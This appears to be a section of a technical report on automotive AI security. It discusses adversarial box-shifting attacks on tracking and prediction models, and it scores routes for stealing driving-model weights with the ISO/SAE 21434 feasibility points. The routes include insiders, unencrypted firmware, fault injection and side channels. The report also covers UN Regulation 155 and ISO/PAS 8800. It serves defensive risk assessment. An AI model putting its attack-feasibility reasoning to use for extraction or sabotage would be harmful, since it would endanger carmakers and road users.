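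No experiment here changed only the tracker. An attacker who knows how trackers generally work, but not the victim's constants, could look for an error that works with several plausible values. Suppose the attacker in the parked-car example keeps the forward error the same but shifts the newest box 0.6 metres towards the lane instead of 0.4. Without filtering, the forecast puts the parked car 1.2 metres to the left of the lane's middle after three seconds. If the filter corrects only halfway, the forecast puts it 0.9 metres to the right. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide, their paths overlap in both cases. Lou and colleagues used the same approach for speed, but it works only if the attacker can produce a large enough error. Against a filter that corrected by only a tenth, the attacker would need a shift of several metres, and the shifts they measured were mostly under one metre.

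For camera detectors, the weights matter a great deal when the attacker wants to move a box by a particular distance, but less when any wrong answer will do and the attacker can test on the same car, as with the speed-limit signs and the stickers that misled a Tesla. These experiments provide no comparable figure for LiDAR detectors, which Lou and colleagues' attacker has to fool. Their transfer test changed the predictor but apparently left the attacker with the victim's detector, which is probably the hardest of the three models to obtain.

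## Rating the routes with the car industry's risk method

A carmaker protecting its driving models has to compare threats as different as a dishonest engineer leaking them and a stranger extracting them from a car's circuit board. The usual method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Analysts rate how feasible each attack is, on four levels from very low to high, and how much harm it would do. They then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

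The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility. Breier and Hou show that two of them rate the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as very low. One assigns that rating automatically. The other multiplies four scores, and the product for a physical attack can't exceed 0.91, while the "very low" range extends to 1.05. These two methods are of little use here because they give the same rating to extracting models from a purchased car with unencrypted firmware and from one with encrypted weights. The third method adds up points for the attacker's effort, so it can rate the two cases differently.

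### Points for effort

Analysts score five factors. Elapsed time includes finding a weakness as well as developing and carrying out the attack. Knowledge of the item depends on how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs, and the window of opportunity on how freely the attacker can get at the target. The other two factors are expertise and equipment. Breier and Hou give these values:

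| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke tools 9 |

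A sum of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives the same boundaries, except that it splits the top level in two. It gives 10 points for a period of up to six months, while Breier and Hou give 17. The calculations below use 17 because Breier and Hou present their table as the car standard's own, whereas the other paper refers to ISO/IEC 18045, a general standard for evaluating IT security. Carmakers may choose different values, since the table is only an example in the informative part of the car standard, as *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) points out.

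### One older car, scored in full

The scores below assume that the attacker wants the detection, tracking and prediction models of one type of vehicle, or the single network that replaces them, in a form that ordinary machine-learning tools can run. They are the author's own judgement, not published ratings.

An attacker can buy a car with unencrypted firmware, like the Tesla that Tencent studied, and work on it undisturbed, so the window of opportunity scores 0. Knowledge also scores 0, because the attacker can find what is needed in the car or in publications. Breier and Hou recommend this score unless there is evidence that the attacker needs guarded information that a unit of the same type wouldn't reveal. Equipment scores 0 because a publicly described flaw in the chip gives access. Reconstructing a network from compiled code takes an expert, so expertise scores 6.

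Time is the hardest factor to score. Copying the files might take a few days, but Tencent's team didn't try to reconstruct the compiled layers, and nobody has published how long that takes. Allowing up to six months gives 17 points:

17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 23, or low feasibility

If the reconstruction took only a month, the sum would be 10 and the rating would skip medium and go to high. If six months counted for 10 points, as in the other paper, the sum would be 16 and the rating medium. If the attacker also needed fault-injection tools, the sum would be 27 and the rating very low. Reasonable analysts could therefore give the same car any of the four ratings.

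The risk value also depends on the harm, and stealing a model doesn't injure anyone by itself. Breier and Hou write that disclosing a secret key affects safety only if the key gives access to a safety-relevant function, and the same reasoning applies to a model's weights. An analyst would have to either rate the whole attack, including the objects beside the parked car, or treat the theft as a commercial loss. The standard rates harm to road users but lets a company add categories for its own assets. If the analyst judged the final harm severe, the risk value would be 3 for low feasibility and 5 for high feasibility.

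### Five routes to the same models

| Route | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum and level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1: copying takes days | 3: an ordinary engineer can load the files | 11: few employees may open them | 1: daily access, but logged | 0: a laptop | 16, medium |
| Older car, unencrypted firmware | 17: network to reconstruct | 6: compiled code to interpret | 0: found in the car | 0: own car | 0: publicly described flaw | 23, low |
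| Current car, encrypted weights | 19: keys, file format and network | 8: hardware and machine learning | 0: found in the car | 0: own car or board | 4: fault-injection tools | 31, very low |
| Laboratory side channel | 19: no complete extraction so far | 8: signal analysis and machine learning | 7: architecture and exact inputs | 0: own board | 4: probe and oscilloscope | 38, very low |
| Vehicle running a public stack | 0: a download | 3: able to run the software | 0: published | 0: always online | 0: a computer | 3, high |

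The insider's score applies only if the engineer can access the finished weights, but the court cases mostly concern source code. The score for the public stack depends on the vehicle running the published weights, as a car with standard openpilot does.

One change is enough to move each route to another level:

| Route | Change | New sum and level |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Whole teams may open the weights, not just a few people (knowledge 7) | 12, high |
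| Older car, unencrypted firmware | Reconstruction takes a month (time 4) | 10, high |
| Current car, encrypted weights | A published procedure cuts the work to a month (time 4) | 16, medium |
| Laboratory side channel | A better method cuts the work to a month (time 4) | 23, low |
| Vehicle running a public stack | The operator retrains the models and keeps the weights secret (knowledge 11) | 14, medium |

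The last rating is too high, because an attacker can't download weights that the operator keeps secret and would have to use one of the other routes. For the side channel, only a change in time changes the rating. Even if a layman could do the work, the sum would still be 30.

When several routes lead to the same result, the standard's example uses the highest rating among them. For a current car with encrypted weights, that is the insider route's rating of medium. Better encryption would make the hardware routes even harder but wouldn't change the overall rating. If the carmaker instead kept the weights on servers from which engineers couldn't download them, the insider's window might be rated difficult. The insider's sum would then be 25, and every route to that car's models would rate very low.

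### Effort and probability

The points measure the effort an attack takes. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* equates a low sum with a higher likelihood of success, which is reasonable if someone is already trying, but a low sum doesn't mean that an attempt is likely. An attack on a car running public software would score 3 even if nobody wanted to carry it out, and an insider's score stays the same if a competitor offers him a job.

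Analysts also apply the method inconsistently. Breier and Hou cite criticism from within the industry that the method's results often don't reflect reality and that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. They also cite Schröder and Breier's study of machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that a single value can't express the attacker's effort. These problems are a reason to treat the sums above as a rough ordering.

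The method is especially poor at rating attacks in which an outsider deceives an employee. The outsider needs no confidential knowledge beforehand, because the employee supplies it. Scoring knowledge as 0 for this reason reduces the insider's sum from 16 to 5, or high feasibility. But the outsider also has no access of his own, and leaving the knowledge score unchanged while scoring the window as difficult raises the sum to 25, or very low feasibility. Both choices are defensible. How convincing the outsider is and how carefully staff check requests probably matter most, but none of the five factors measures either.

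### The first extraction and the next

Because elapsed time includes the time spent finding the weakness, the same attack is rated much more feasible after someone publishes it. Breier and Hou give the example of an electromagnetic pulse that makes a chip accept unauthorized software. The first attacker gets 27 points, or very low feasibility, while a later attacker who owns a unit of the same type gets 11 points, or high feasibility. Smart card evaluators avoid this problem by scoring the effort of developing an attack separately from that of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make that distinction.

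The difference is even greater for models. A follower who uses a published attack on a chip still needs a chip and some tools. Someone who receives a copy of the extracted weights needs neither, and would score about 3, the same as for a public stack. One successful extraction could lower a current car's score from 31 to about 3, if every car of that car model carries the same weights. Tesla locks the decryption key to each car's computer, but this doesn't help once the weights have leaked.

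Breier and Hou propose several corrections. Analysts should normally score an attack as if the attacker were repeating a known one, and give a chip no credit for resistance until there is evidence of it. The evidence should be stronger when one successful attack affects other vehicles. They list proprietary models among the assets to consider. If stealing weights shared by a whole fleet could have major or severe consequences, their rules would require test results from hardware that represents the production version, not just a supplier's description of its protections. But their scores are their own estimates, and they haven't tested whether independent teams would reach the same ratings.

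### Published ratings of similar attacks

Nobody appears to have published an ISO/SAE 21434 rating for the theft of a complete set of driving models. The closest is probably a rating from ThreatSurf, an automated method that Breier and Hou discuss. It rates the feasibility of extracting firmware through a hardware attack as very low, because it assumes that the attacker needs bespoke equipment and has a difficult window of opportunity. Those two factors alone add 17 points to the attack's difficulty score. The assumption fits a thief with a few minutes at someone else's car, but not the students in Berlin, who had their own circuit board and cheap equipment.

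Aaryan and Zhou grade how readily an attacker could deploy various attacks. They give "medium" to BarraCUDA, which extracted some of a network's weights, and to DeepTheft, which infers a network's architecture from a processor's power and frequency readings. These grades are broad judgements, with no points given for the separate factors. They apply to the attacks as demonstrated, neither of which produced a complete driving model.

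Another approach is to rate attacks that need the model and count the model as knowledge the attacker must have. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) does this for attacks on vehicle cameras, basing the knowledge score on whether a paper assumes white-box, gray-box or black-box access. This is convenient because most papers state which access they assume. But knowledge can add at most 11 points, while getting the models from the older car in the example above scored 23. An analyst who uses only the knowledge score could therefore make a white-box attack look much easier than it is.

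ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, show how much the rating can change when an attacker doesn't need confidential information. In a simulation, they falsified the lane position that a car's sensor reports to its steering controller. One attacker knew the equations and settings behind the controller, while the other had only recordings of the car's internal messages. Both pushed the car about 1.25 metres off course. The informed attacker scored 21, or low feasibility, and the other scored 8, or high. Of the 13 points between them, 7 came from knowledge, 3 from time and 3 from expertise.

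A surrogate detector that worked as well as the victim's own would have a similar effect on an attack's rating. But ud din and Ahmed's attacker only had to fit a fairly simple formula to recorded data, and the camouflage experiments suggest that a surrogate detector is a much poorer substitute.

### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

The ratings matter for regulatory approval as well as a company's own planning. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires the risk assessment for a new type of vehicle to be "exhaustive". The assessment must consider every threat in the regulation's list, and the authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer leaves any out. The manufacturer must also protect the vehicle with measures proportionate to the risks it identifies.

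The regulation doesn't prescribe the point method. It mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what the approval authority's staff should know about. But the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the regulation's requirements as closely matching the standard's.

The annex printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) links each threat to a countermeasure. Threat 19.1 is the extraction of copyright or proprietary software from vehicle systems, which the annex calls product piracy. The countermeasure is to control access to the system's data and code. The annex doesn't mention trained models, but this wording probably covers a file of weights stored in a car. It doesn't require encryption, and a manufacturer could comply by assessing the threat, rating it very low and applying ordinary access controls.

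The rating can also affect what the authority tests. The authority checks a sample of the manufacturer's security measures on an actual vehicle and must focus on the risks rated high in the assessment, though not only on those. If the manufacturer rated model extraction as a low risk, the authority is less likely to test the protection against it. However, the manufacturer must have a process for keeping its assessment current, so it should reconsider the rating when someone publishes an extraction.

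The annex covers people less thoroughly. It lists insiders who abuse their access to back-end servers, and requires security controls to reduce that risk. But it means servers connected with vehicles in the field, which may not include the repository where engineers store training code. The annex also lists people, such as an owner, operator or maintenance engineer, whom an attacker tricks into loading malware or enabling an attack. The countermeasure is to give each person only the access they need. An employee who unwittingly sends weights to an outsider might count as enabling an attack, but the examples suggest that this entry is meant for people who handle the vehicle.

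### Newer standards and trained models

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals directly with machine learning in cars. Its scope text, reproduced in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, includes trained models, but the danger it addresses is unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs or errors in such elements. That covers a detector that misplaces a parked car but not the theft of a copy of a detector that works correctly. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, a trade article, reports that the document stresses the need for robust cybersecurity, but the article describes this only in general terms.

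Two later documents are more relevant to extraction, although as Breier and Hou describe them, neither is specifically about trained models. SAE J3101-4, from 2026, surveys side-channel and fault-injection attacks on automotive electronics and lists countermeasures for manufacturers to consider. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which was still going through publication when Breier and Hou wrote, introduces a target for how feasible an attack may remain after the manufacturer has added its protections. A carmaker could use it to require that the feasibility of extracting weights from its vehicles' computers be rated "low" or below, and ask its chip supplier for evidence that the chip meets that target.
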